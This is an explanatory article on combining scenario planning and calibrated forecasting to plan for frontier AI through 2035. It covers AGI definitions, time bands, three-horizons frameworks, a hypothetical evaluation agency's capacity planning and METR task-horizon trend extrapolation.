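# Scenario planning and time-banded forecasting of frontier AI to 2035

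## What forecasts, scenarios and time bands are

Scenario planning and probability forecasting are two methods for making decisions that depend on what the world will be like in some later year. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a scenario planner describes several quite different ways events could unfold and checks whether a plan would work in each. An outlook on artificial intelligence (AI) to 2035 needs both, because the evidence gets weaker further into the future. Measurements are a fair guide for a few years and informed opinion for a few more, but after that there is little to use except disciplined imagination. Time bands are periods defined by which of these kinds of evidence is still useful.

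### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given moment. A model that can write software, draft contracts and help plan laboratory work could qualify, but a chess program could not, because it does only one task. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, similarly defines frontier AI as cutting-edge systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because a model leaves this category when better ones arrive, an outlook to 2035 concerns a succession of systems, most of which nobody has built yet.

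A forecast is a statement about the future that carries a probability or a range and that people can later check. An invented example is a 60 per cent chance that some AI system will complete half of a fixed set of week-long programming tasks before the end of 2028. In *Strategic Foresight*, a survey of methods for the Swiss civil protection authorities, Kohler (2021) says that forecasts have an advantage over scenarios because events can prove forecasts wrong. Forecasts lose this advantage when their wording is vague. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports a talk in which Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, said that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. He added that eminent experts have little reason to give a number, since they mostly stand to lose by it.

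Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of a hundred statements about AI a 70 per cent probability, about seventy should come true. Kohler notes that most people are overconfident, in that fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes fall within the ranges they say they are 80 per cent sure of. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative by giving every question the same average probability, so Tetlock also asks for resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that will not.

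Many forecasts start from a baseline, the path a quantity would follow if its past trend continued and nothing unprecedented happened. If the computing power behind the largest AI training runs has tripled every year (again an invented rate), the baseline for two years ahead is nine times today's figure. It can be hard to decide what counts as continuing a trend. From 2006 onwards, the International Energy Agency assumed in its outlooks that yearly solar installations would stay near their level at the time, and Kohler shows that actual installations repeatedly rose far above the projections. Assuming that the growth would continue, instead of the level, would have produced a very different baseline from the same data.

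A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Planners use it to test their plans, not to predict what will happen, and they don't assign it a probability. For example, a scenario for 2035 might describe a world where electricity shortages limit the size of training runs from 2029, cheap copies of older models spread everywhere, and regulators face thousands of moderately capable systems instead of five powerful ones.

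Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. AI is a clear case. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how soon advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be. Kohler reserves the term for the extreme case, where the outcomes themselves are unknown. The wider usage suits AI better, since most disputes about it concern known outcomes that nobody can rank by likelihood.

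### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

People who talk about "the future of AI" often mean different kinds of future without noticing. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) distinguishes several kinds. A possible future might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet, such as a learning method that would let a home computer match today's largest models. A plausible future could happen under our present understanding of how the world works, such as a long shortage of advanced chips. A probable future is likely to happen, usually based on current trends, such as AI systems in 2028 handling longer tasks than they do now. A preferred future is one that someone thinks ought to happen, so it varies from person to person. A regulator might prefer a world in which every developer gives outside evaluators access to a model before releasing it.

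The first three classes nest inside one another, from broad to narrow, with the baseline, which Voros calls the "projected" future, at the narrow end. Preferred futures can fall anywhere in the scheme, including among the unlikely ones. Voros added a class of "preposterous" futures after meeting people who refused even to discuss some ideas. This class matters in practice for AI, where a sober forecast from a few years ago can look timid today. All of these labels are judgements made in the present, and they change over time. The Apollo 11 moon landing, for example, moved through most of the classes, from preposterous to projected, before it happened. Forecasters work mainly with probable futures, and scenario planners with all plausible ones.

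### Two traditions

The US Air Force founded RAND in 1948 to study strategy against the Soviet Union, and researchers there soon worked on scenarios and methods for pooling expert forecasts. Most accounts, including SRI's *Scenario planning*, trace scenario planning to the RAND strategist Herman Kahn. According to the encyclopedia article *Scenario planning*, Kahn described the future in stories written as if by people living in it, and adopted the word "scenarios" for them. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and applied the method to social and public policy there. In France, at about the same time, Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Études Prospectives and developed what he called *la prospective*. Berger's scenarios were normative, describing a desirable future to guide public policy.

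The best-known business version came from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, the economist who directed its studies of the business environment from 1971 to 1981, described how it developed in *Scenarios* (1985). Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead, which was too short for oil projects, and assumed the future would be more of the same. An in-house study looking ahead to 2000 suggested that this assumption was wrong and that the market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers. Wack, then at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach. He combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. These did not help anyone make decisions, and neither did the first set that Shell's top managers saw.

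According to Wack, separating what was already determined from what was still uncertain did help. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares about a week later, and anyone who knows the rain has fallen can foresee it. The planners reasoned about Iran in the same way. Its oil reserves shrank fast relative to its production under every one of their scenarios, so they concluded that Iran would switch from increasing production to raising prices. Shell's managers had therefore already thought about an event like the 1973 oil crisis when it came, though not about its date. This account comes from Wack, who ran the programme, and a single success is weak evidence for a method. His argument against relying on forecasts is better supported. He wrote that forecasts are often right because the world often does not change, but that they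 fail at the major shifts, when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

The success of scenario planning attracted imitators, and many different techniques emerged. *The Origins and Evolution of Scenario Techniques in Long Range Business Planning* (Bradfield, Wright and colleagues, 2005) quotes another writer who called the result "methodological chaos".

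Forecasters instead moved towards numbers and records. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s, a panel of experts answers the same questions several times. The members answer anonymously, and between rounds they read the group's median and the reasons behind the extreme answers. This is meant to keep a dominant colleague, or the embarrassment of changing one's mind in public, from deciding the outcome.

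Delphi organises opinions but does not show whose opinion deserves weight. Finding that out requires recording forecasts and later checking them against events. In 1988 Tetlock asked political experts how likely the Soviet Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power within five years. When he asked them after the collapse what they had said, Kohler relates, they remembered figures that were on average 31 percentage points higher than the ones they had given. Forecasting tournaments avoid relying on memory, because many people put probabilities on the same questions and the organisers score everyone against what happened. In 2011 the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to create, entered a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It picked out the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers, the "superforecasters", and did very well against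 rival approaches. About 70 per cent of them kept that rank from one year to the next, which is hard to explain by luck. But the skill is limited to short-range questions. Tetlock's earlier experts in politics and economics did little better than chance on questions five years out.

By 2021, scenario planners and forecasters disagreed on principle. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), scenario planners believe there are too many possible futures for anyone to say more than whether one is plausible, a view that forecasters reject. The pair's earlier *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021) proposes combining the two approaches by having planners write scenarios and then judge how likely each one is.

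### Why AI brings the two together

Frontier AI systems have improved very quickly. In June 2026, the Government Office for Science cited measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of the length of software task that the best systems complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The Office also warned that the measurements cover one kind of task at partial reliability, and do not imply equal autonomy on other kinds of task.

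Some of the forces behind this movement are regular enough to forecast. In a review drafted by language models and directed and checked by human researchers, Sarma and colleagues single out three. These are computing power, whose growth follows from the economics of hardware; capital investment, which reflects the judgment of people with money at stake; and scaling laws, which describe the steady relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance. A plan for 2028 should take all three into account.

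None of them is a safe guide to 2035. According to the same review, leading tests of AI ability often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. An outlook to 2035 would have to cover several generations of tests that nobody has written yet. Growth in money, chips and electricity also eventually reaches limits. Kohler cites a famous case of ignoring such limits. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated human population growth and arrived at an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

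Kohler also offers a way to see the two traditions as parts of one job, through a scale of uncertainty with five levels. At the top, people do not know what could happen. Writing scenarios brings them down a level, to a list of futures that they cannot rank. Ranking the futures brings them down another, and attaching probabilities one more. For frontier AI the level depends on the year in question. A time band, then, is a stretch of future years for which the same kind of evidence and method is suitable: extending a test score by two years belongs in one band, and a story about the world economy of 2035 in another. (So-called three-horizon frameworks, in spite of the name, sort change by its character more than by its date.)

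Researchers still disagree about how much planners should rely on probabilities. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat AI forecasts much as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for what is plausible and serious without waiting for agreement on the odds. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a joint method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that relies more on probabilities. The method breaks each scenario down into drivers and observable signals, turns the signals into questions with checkable answers, and feeds forecasters' probabilities back into the scenarios. The paper presents this as exploratory. An organisation with a fixed budget will still want a method like this for the nearer years, because it cannot prepare equally for everything. For the mid-2030s, the advice of Sarma and colleagues looks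 safer, because few of the important questions will be answered in time for forecasters to correct their estimates.

### An agency with a decision to make

A hypothetical public agency examines frontier AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It has 40 evaluators and can thoroughly examine six systems a year. All figures about the agency, here and later, are illustrative. The agency must decide now how much evaluation capacity to build by 2028, 2030 and 2035. This capacity consists of staff, computing power, secure premises and test problems that no developer has seen.

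The agency has to make different kinds of commitment for 2028, 2030 and 2035. Evaluators who join next year will be experienced by 2028. A secure computing site might take three years to plan and build, so one of the next budgets has to fund it if it is to be ready by 2030. For 2035 the agency can do little more than lay foundations, such as university courses, legal powers and a site with room to grow. The agency risks letting systems reach the public after shallow tests or none if it builds too little, and paying specialists to maintain tests that every new model passes if it builds too much or the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues favour growth. They call for sustained funding of evaluation outside the companies that build the models, and warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. They do not say how many evaluators that takes, which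 the finance ministry will want to know.

The agency's questions, each with the step of the work that answers it:

- What exactly do we need to know, and for which years? Choosing the question and the time bands.
- What will systems be able to do in 2028 if present trends hold? Extending measured trends.
- How likely are the developments that would change our workload by 2030? Collecting expert probabilities.
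- If systems can work alone for weeks, how long and how costly does a test become? Tracing implications.
- What if progress leaps ahead or stalls? Allowing for breaks in the trend.
- What different worlds might we be working in by 2035? Building scenarios.
- Which plan for hiring and building holds up across all of these? Testing decisions.
- How will we notice that we were wrong, and what do we change then? Scoring the forecasts and revising the scenarios.

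## Choosing what to forecast and dividing the years to 2035

Before the agency asks how fast AI will improve, it has to decide which events it cares about and how far ahead each kind of evidence can support a forecast. Much of the public argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human intellectual work. Nobody could score "AGI by 2035" as a forecast, because two people could look at the same world on 31 December 2035 and disagree about whether it had come true. One might judge by the best system in any laboratory, and the other by employment figures.

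### Capability, deployment and a changed society

Sarma and colleagues divide the path from a new capability to societal change into three stages. The capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when companies have built the capability into widely used products or routines. Societal change comes when the effects are measurable on a large scale, for instance in productivity, labour markets or national security.

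Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast economic change. The review contrasts a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" with an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, since firms could need the fifteen years in between to buy the systems and reorganise their work before the effects appear in the national accounts. Some disagreements remain, though, even when experts share a definition.

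Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be for AI. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and the review cites ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But ChatGPT's growth shows only how quickly a capability can reach users, whereas the long delay with electricity came after factories had begun to use it. Fast adoption is therefore not enough to predict an early jump in productivity. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later gap might also shrink, because sufficiently capable systems could help with their own deployment.

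The right stage to forecast depends on the decision. Dangerous capabilities can do harm before they spread widely, so a safety agency has to watch what systems can do. A ministry that plans retraining can wait for changes in employment, because these leave it more time to adjust. Some frameworks also use the amount of computing power used in training as a marker. Officials can check this more easily than a system's capabilities, but it does not determine them, and developers can stay just below a threshold.

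### What people mean by AGI

AGI was once a technical term, but Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that its meaning has slipped. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. The last column below adds the problem each one poses for someone writing a forecasting question.

| Definition | What would count | Problem for the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Doing "most economically valuable work" at human level or above | Which tasks, and how many make "most" |
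| High-level machine intelligence | Carrying out most professions at least as well as a typical person | Whether physical work counts |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Matching or beating the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Recruiting the best professionals for a comparison |
| Cognitive equivalence | Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory | How to weigh the ten areas |
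| Autonomous goal-pursuit | Forming and pursuing complex goals without a person specifying the method | Telling a system's own goal from an instruction |
| Recursive self-improvement | Automating all or nearly all AI research and development | Outsiders see little of the work |
| Automated science | Conducting novel research, from hypothesis to experiment, at expert level | How much human help to allow |
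| Transformative AI | Changing the economy or society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Statistics show the change late |

Seven of these describe abilities. Transformative AI describes an effect on the world, so a date for it refers to a different stage from the others. The cognitive definition has the advantage of producing a score, which is 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5. Established labels can also vary in meaning, even within one document. The same review's summary describes high-level machine intelligence as machines outperforming humans at every task, a much higher bar than the one in its second chapter and in the table. Differences like this can shift survey dates by decades.

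In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally agreed. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still places AGI in the future, but sooner than he used to. In December 2025 he put it five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he put it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. An outsider cannot tell whether Hassabis and Huang disagree about what Astra can do or only about what "AGI" means.

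A forecasting question based on a precise benchmark can still be ambiguous. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal by itself. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects any developer's model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state between requests. A question about passing 90 per cent would have had two defensible answers unless it specified the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, warned that even a full score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzle environments lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

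### Turning "AGI by 2035" into questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a useful checklist in its instructions to an AI agent that drafts questions. A full question has a title, the background a forecaster needs, and resolution criteria that explain exactly how someone will determine the answer. Whoever writes the question must define every relevant term, check that nobody knows the answer yet, and make sure that a source will exist on the closing date to settle the outcome unambiguously.

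To apply this to "AGI by 2035", a safety agency might start by choosing the capability stage and the economic definition. "Most economically valuable work" is too broad to test, so the agency picks a demanding sample of it, such as software projects that take a skilled engineer several weeks. It then fixes the conditions: the harness, a spending limit, no human help after the first instruction, and a single system doing all the work. The last condition avoids crediting one system with the work of several. OpenAI said that an internal model had generated its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified the result. The AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several systems together are not necessarily abilities of Astra. Finally, the agency sets the closing date and names the source,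 with a substitute in case it stops publishing.

The slogan then becomes at least three questions, one for each stage. The thresholds here are invented.

| Stage | Question | Source that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2030, will a single AI system complete at least half of a secret set of 40 software projects, each worth two weeks or more of a skilled engineer's time, without human help? | The agency's published test results |
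| Deployment | In the official business survey for 2032, will at least 30 per cent of firms with more than 250 employees report that AI systems complete whole projects for them? | The national statistics office |
| Changed society | From 2031 to 2035, will output per hour worked grow by more than 3 per cent a year on average? | The first full official estimate published in 2036 |

These questions are still imperfect. A developer may have had a capable system for months before the agency tests one, so the answer to the first question is the date the capability was demonstrated, not the date it first existed. Productivity could rise for reasons unrelated to AI, so the third answer can be interpreted only alongside the second.

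Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to reduce AGI to something verifiable, and that this narrower target is easier to reach. Platform forecasts therefore probably give earlier dates than surveys that use a broader definition. Asking about many different tasks reduces this bias. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten substantially different tasks and specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Setting the threshold in advance prevents people from changing it after seeing the results, though they can still dispute the choice of tasks.

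### Two frameworks with the same name

Each question also needs a time band in the years to 2035. Planners often use a three-horizon framework to divide up the future, but there are two such frameworks, and they sort different things.

One three-horizons framework, from the McKinsey consultants Baghai, Coley and White, concerns a company's portfolio of businesses. *The Alchemy of Growth* advises managers to defend the core businesses, build new ones and seed options for the future at the same time. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*, horizon one contains the businesses that earn most of the profit now. Horizon two contains rising ventures that could earn a lot later but may need considerable investment, and horizon three contains small bets such as research projects, pilots and minority stakes. An AI developer might have a paid chatbot in horizon one, a young laboratory automation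 business in horizon two and a small share of a robotics start-up in horizon three. The framework's time axis shows ventures maturing from one horizon to the next, but it does not mean that managers should leave horizon three until later.

Bill Sharpe, Anthony Hodgson and Andrew Curry developed the other framework for thinking about how whole systems change. Sharpe and Hodgson used it in a British government project in 2006, and Curry and Hodgson published a 2008 article on it in the *Journal of Futures Studies*. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) describes the horizons as three patterns in how people do things. The first is business as usual, which is losing its fit with changing conditions. The third is its eventual successor, which already exists on the fringes. The second is the turbulent zone between them, where people try out innovations. H3Uni's *Three Horizons*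 states that all three are always present, and calls the early signs of the successor "pockets of the future in the present".

A central task in this framework is to work out whether an innovation will help the successor system grow or only prolong the old one. Hodgson and Sharpe (2007), in *Deepening Futures with System Structure*, give the example of London's congestion charge, which exempted electric vehicles to lower emissions. If the exemption leads someone to give up public transport and drive into the city, the new technology has prolonged the old pattern of car use. A manager, an entrepreneur and a visionary would each see such a policy differently, and the method brings their outlooks into one conversation.

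Both frameworks hold that people must attend to all three horizons today. The McKinsey version helps a company divide its money and attention among businesses, while the other helps a group discuss a transition. Neither has strong evidence behind it here. Sharpe and colleagues say their paper reports what facilitators learned from about 180 uses and does not test whether the method works.

### A forecast with three tests of validity

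Hodgson and Sharpe wrote in 2007 that their method rests on "structural insight rather than calendar time", but they had attached dates to it in 2006. *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Technology Forward Look*, which they wrote for the UK government's Foresight programme, had to cover the next 50 years, although even major technology roadmaps stopped at 15 to 20. They used horizons of about 10, 25 and 50 years and judged claims about each one differently.

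For the first decade, a claim had to describe technology that experts considered well within known methods or an extension of them. One example was Moore's law, which the report describes as the number of components on a chip doubling about every 18 months. Sharpe and Hodgson saw it as a shared intention of the semiconductor industry, which set itself targets and planned inventions to meet them. Trends of this kind, including those in AI, are only as reliable as the plans and money behind them.

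The validity of forecasts about 25 years ahead rested on peer-reviewed research, research proposals and "Grand Challenges" (public contests to solve a hard technical problem). A group of experts could form a reasonable picture of what would be possible, but not of what form it would take or when it would arrive. In one such contest, for self-driving vehicles, no entrant got further than 10 miles along a 132-mile desert course in 2004, but five vehicles finished it in 2005.

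For the 50-year horizon, Sharpe and Hodgson asked only that a vision be plausible and relevant and not arbitrarily violate current knowledge. One of their examples was the "singularity", the idea that within 50 years people would invent smarter-than-human intelligence and so cause a fundamental break in history. They included it because knowledgeable people believed in it and were working towards it.

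Twenty years later, that example no longer fits its horizon. The year 2026 falls inside the report's 25-year stretch, and researchers now compare AI systems with people on published tests. The claims about Astra may be wrong, but researchers now have evidence they can use to dispute them. This change in the kind of evidence available about machine intelligence is a better reason to reclassify a subject than the passage of time.

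### Blank's objection and Baghai's reply

In *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model*, Blank, an entrepreneur who teaches start-up methods, criticises attaching dates to the McKinsey horizons. Some organisations gave new features 3 to 12 months, business extensions 24 to 36 months, and disruptive products 36 to 72 months. Blank argues that disruption can now arrive as fast as routine improvement, because newcomers combine technologies that already exist. Uber needed only drivers, a smartphone app and a new business model. Newcomers also have no old systems to maintain, so an established organisation that expects disruption in year five may face it in year one.

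Mehrdad Baghai replied in the comments below the article that he and his co-authors had designed a framework for managing growth, not innovation, and had never meant the horizons to have fixed lengths. In their book, they told each company to choose its own timing. Some forest-products companies saw horizon three as 10 to 20 years away, while semiconductor companies saw it as 18 months away. Blank accepted these points but answered that people had come to associate the horizons with dates over the years, and that he had wanted to warn them of the harm.

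Another reader gave an example that supports Blank's argument. A drug company might develop both a digital health product and a biosimilar, which is a close equivalent of an existing biological medicine. The biosimilar is routine but could take five to seven years, while the potentially disruptive digital product takes two to three. Baghai replied that his horizons depend on when a business affects earnings, so a disruptive product could fall in horizon one.

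Baghai is right about the book, and Blank is right about the way many people use it. Blank's examples show that a development's novelty is not a reason to assume it is many years away. They do not show that disruption is usually fast, because he chose successful disruptions and concedes that others take a long time.

### Time bands for frontier AI

Time bands for AI can use Sharpe and Hodgson's separate tests of validity and Baghai's point that the right length for a band depends on the field. AI is closer to semiconductors than to forestry, so its bands should be short. The division below is an illustration. No study has tested its dates, and another planner could reasonably move either boundary by a year.

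| Band | Main evidence | Test that the evidence must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Trend band, to the end of 2027 | Measured trends | The measure still registers progress, and recent results have stayed within the forecast range |
| Conditional band, 2028–2030 | Conditional forecasts | People can write checkable questions whose answers will arrive in time to be useful |
| Scenario band, 2031–2035 | Scenarios | Each account is plausible, relevant to the decision and consistent with itself |

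The trend band is short partly because AI tests often saturate within two years, and partly because several growth rates usually fit the same past data but soon diverge when projected. The end of 2027 is about fifteen months from October 2026, so a test that still works today has a fair chance of lasting most of that time.

From 2028, too much depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. A conditional forecast shows this dependence by estimating one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because comparing them under different investment or diplomatic choices can show how those choices would change the chance of an event. An official who knows only that the event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a particular policy would change it. The band ends in 2030, just over four years away,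 because the experts in Tetlock's early research did little better than chance when forecasting five years ahead. Their record may not apply to AI, but no comparable record exists for AI forecasts that far ahead.

After 2030, even which questions will matter is uncertain, so scenarios become the main tool. Sharpe and colleagues likewise match roadmaps to manageable uncertainty and scenarios to high uncertainty. They also caution that scenarios alone do not reveal a strategy.

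A time band describes which evidence should carry the most weight, but forecasters can use other evidence too. They can still put a probability on an event in 2034, but the agency should not commit to a building based on that estimate.

### When to move a boundary

A boundary should move when the evidence for a quantity starts or stops passing the test for its band, not just because a year has passed. A planner might check every six months whether the measure can still distinguish the best systems from one another and whether the latest results fell within the earlier forecast range. If both are true, the trend band can extend further ahead. If either is false, the planner moves that quantity's boundary back to the present until a better measure has produced enough results to show a trend.

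FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has already reached this point. OpenAI reports a score of 97.6 per cent for Astra, which leaves later systems almost no room to improve. Mathematical ability may keep growing, but this test can no longer measure by how much, so its trend band has ended regardless of the date.

Similarly, a subject can move from scenarios to conditional forecasts once it is specific enough to estimate. Suppose a scenario for 2032 includes an international inspectorate for AI. Until someone proposes one, forecasters have little basis for an estimate. Once governments publish a draft treaty with a signing date, forecasters can estimate the chance that they will sign it, and the subject moves into the conditional band.

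Some events should lead planners to redraw every boundary at once. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers, which are observable values at which people start a prepared action. The first is met when AI systems can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, and the second when they have substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either would undermine scenarios that assume slow progress.

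### Mistakes that dated bands invite

The most dangerous mistake is to assume that developments in the scenario band are far off. The years 2031–2035 form a separate band because the evidence about them is weak, and a development discussed there could arrive earlier. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, according to Sarma and colleagues. If those leaders are right, an organisation that discusses AGI only in its scenarios for 2035 will have no plan for it. Planners should therefore also ask what they would do if each major development in a scenario happened in 2028.

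Another mistake is to use the same dates for quantities that change at different speeds. Scores on an AI test can change within months, while the supply of experienced specialists changes over years. Evaluators who will be 30 in 2035 are already about 21, so a forecaster can usefully estimate the pool of recruits well beyond 2027. With a single cut-off for both, the forecaster would either ignore good evidence about recruits or rely too heavily on weak evidence about AI.

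### The agency's questions and dates

The agency examines systems before public release, so it mainly forecasts capability. It also tracks deployment, because anything a test missed can cause more harm when thousands of firms use the system. It leaves productivity to the finance ministry. It draws separate boundaries (again illustrative) for each quantity that determines its workload.

| Quantity | Measured trends | Conditional forecasts | Scenarios |
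|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tasks that tests must cover | To the end of 2027 | 2028–2029 | From 2030 |
| Systems that need a full examination each year | To the end of 2027 | 2028–2030 | From 2031 |
| Qualified recruits | To the end of 2030 | 2031–2033 | From 2034 |

Next year's hiring is meant to meet the needs of 2028, but the table shows that 2028 falls just beyond the reach of the agency's trends for AI systems. The agency therefore states its assumption that the length of tasks will keep growing at the present rate for one more year, and estimates how many staff each examination will need on that basis. It can recruit for that number and revise the next hiring round if growth slows.

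To plan the secure computing site for 2030, the agency asks forecasters two conditional questions. The first is how likely developers are to submit more than twelve systems in 2029, double what the agency can examine now, if parliament makes examination compulsory by the end of 2027. The second is how likely this is if examination stays voluntary. The organisers will use the agency's own register to resolve the question whose condition comes true, and will cancel the other. If more than twelve submissions are likely only under compulsory examination, the agency can buy the land now and wait for the vote before it builds.

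For 2035, the agency uses scenarios, and it can use Sharpe, Hodgson and Curry's framework to compare the current pattern of evaluation with a possible successor. People now examine finished models one at a time before release. The successor could be continuous automated checking of systems already in use, which some developers might be trying on a small scale today. Software that automates part of an examination could serve either pattern. It might let the same 40 evaluators handle nine systems a year instead of six, or become the basis of continuous checking. The agency can run a small trial of each use in 2027, long before it can tell from its 2035 scenarios which pattern will prevail.

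## Extending measured trends

The agency's hiring plan for 2028 assumes that the tasks AI systems take on will keep getting longer at the present rate. To turn that assumption into a headcount, someone has to measure the rate, extend it and estimate how wrong the result could be. Choosing the data and deciding how far ahead to trust the answer are harder than the arithmetic, which takes a few lines.

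### From a series to a projection

1. Choose a series: one quantity that people have measured in the same way for several years, and that bears on the decision.
2. Take the logarithm of each value and fit a straight line through the results against time. Steady doubling looks like an ever steeper curve on an ordinary chart, but like a straight line on a logarithmic one.
3. Read off the doubling time. With logarithms to base 2, the slope of the line is the number of doublings per year, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time in years.
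4. Project forward. If the latest value is h₀ and the doubling time is D, the value after a further time t is h₀ × 2^(t/D).
5. State the error as a range, separately for each year, because it widens with distance.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks of about 4 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of 12 hours. Task length rose 180-fold in 35 months, which is 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. These two points illustrate the method, but a proper fit uses all the leading models in between, so that one odd result has less effect.

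### How METR measures a task horizon

Lee's figures are task horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because AI systems quickly reach top scores on ordinary tests, and scores from different tests are hard to compare. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A much harder one, a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

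Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the team recorded more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, with automatic scoring, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the task's length for a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50 per cent, so h, the 50 per cent horizon, is the task length at which the system has an even chance of success. The other fitted number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the 80 per cent horizon is shorter than the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and about 10 when β is 0.6.

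The 50 per cent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, in 2025. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days (95 per cent confidence interval 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any single model. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, every model's horizon is too high, but the slope stays about the same.

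### Choices that change the answer

The estimated doubling time depends most on the starting date. In January 2026, METR repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks (Time Horizon 1.1; METR, 2026). The doubling time was about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The last two differ partly because the record barely moved between March 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes, and March 2024, when the best system's was about the same according to the Government Office for Science. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves that year out. Later data have not narrowed the range of estimates much. Poleg, who charts METR's newer results file, gives about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

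The measured trend also depends on the tasks used. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Measured progress became 20 per cent faster even though the models were the same.

A forecaster also has to choose a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon and doubled at almost the same pace. The gap has since varied. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50 per cent and about 70 minutes for 80 per cent, a tenfold difference. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, is listed at 4.9 hours and 49 minutes, a sixfold difference. On the older task set, the 80 per cent figure for Opus 4.5 was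 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An agency that wants to know what people can safely delegate to a system needs the 80 per cent figure. One that looks for dangerous abilities may worry about the horizon at a success rate of 50 per cent or lower, since an attacker can often try again.

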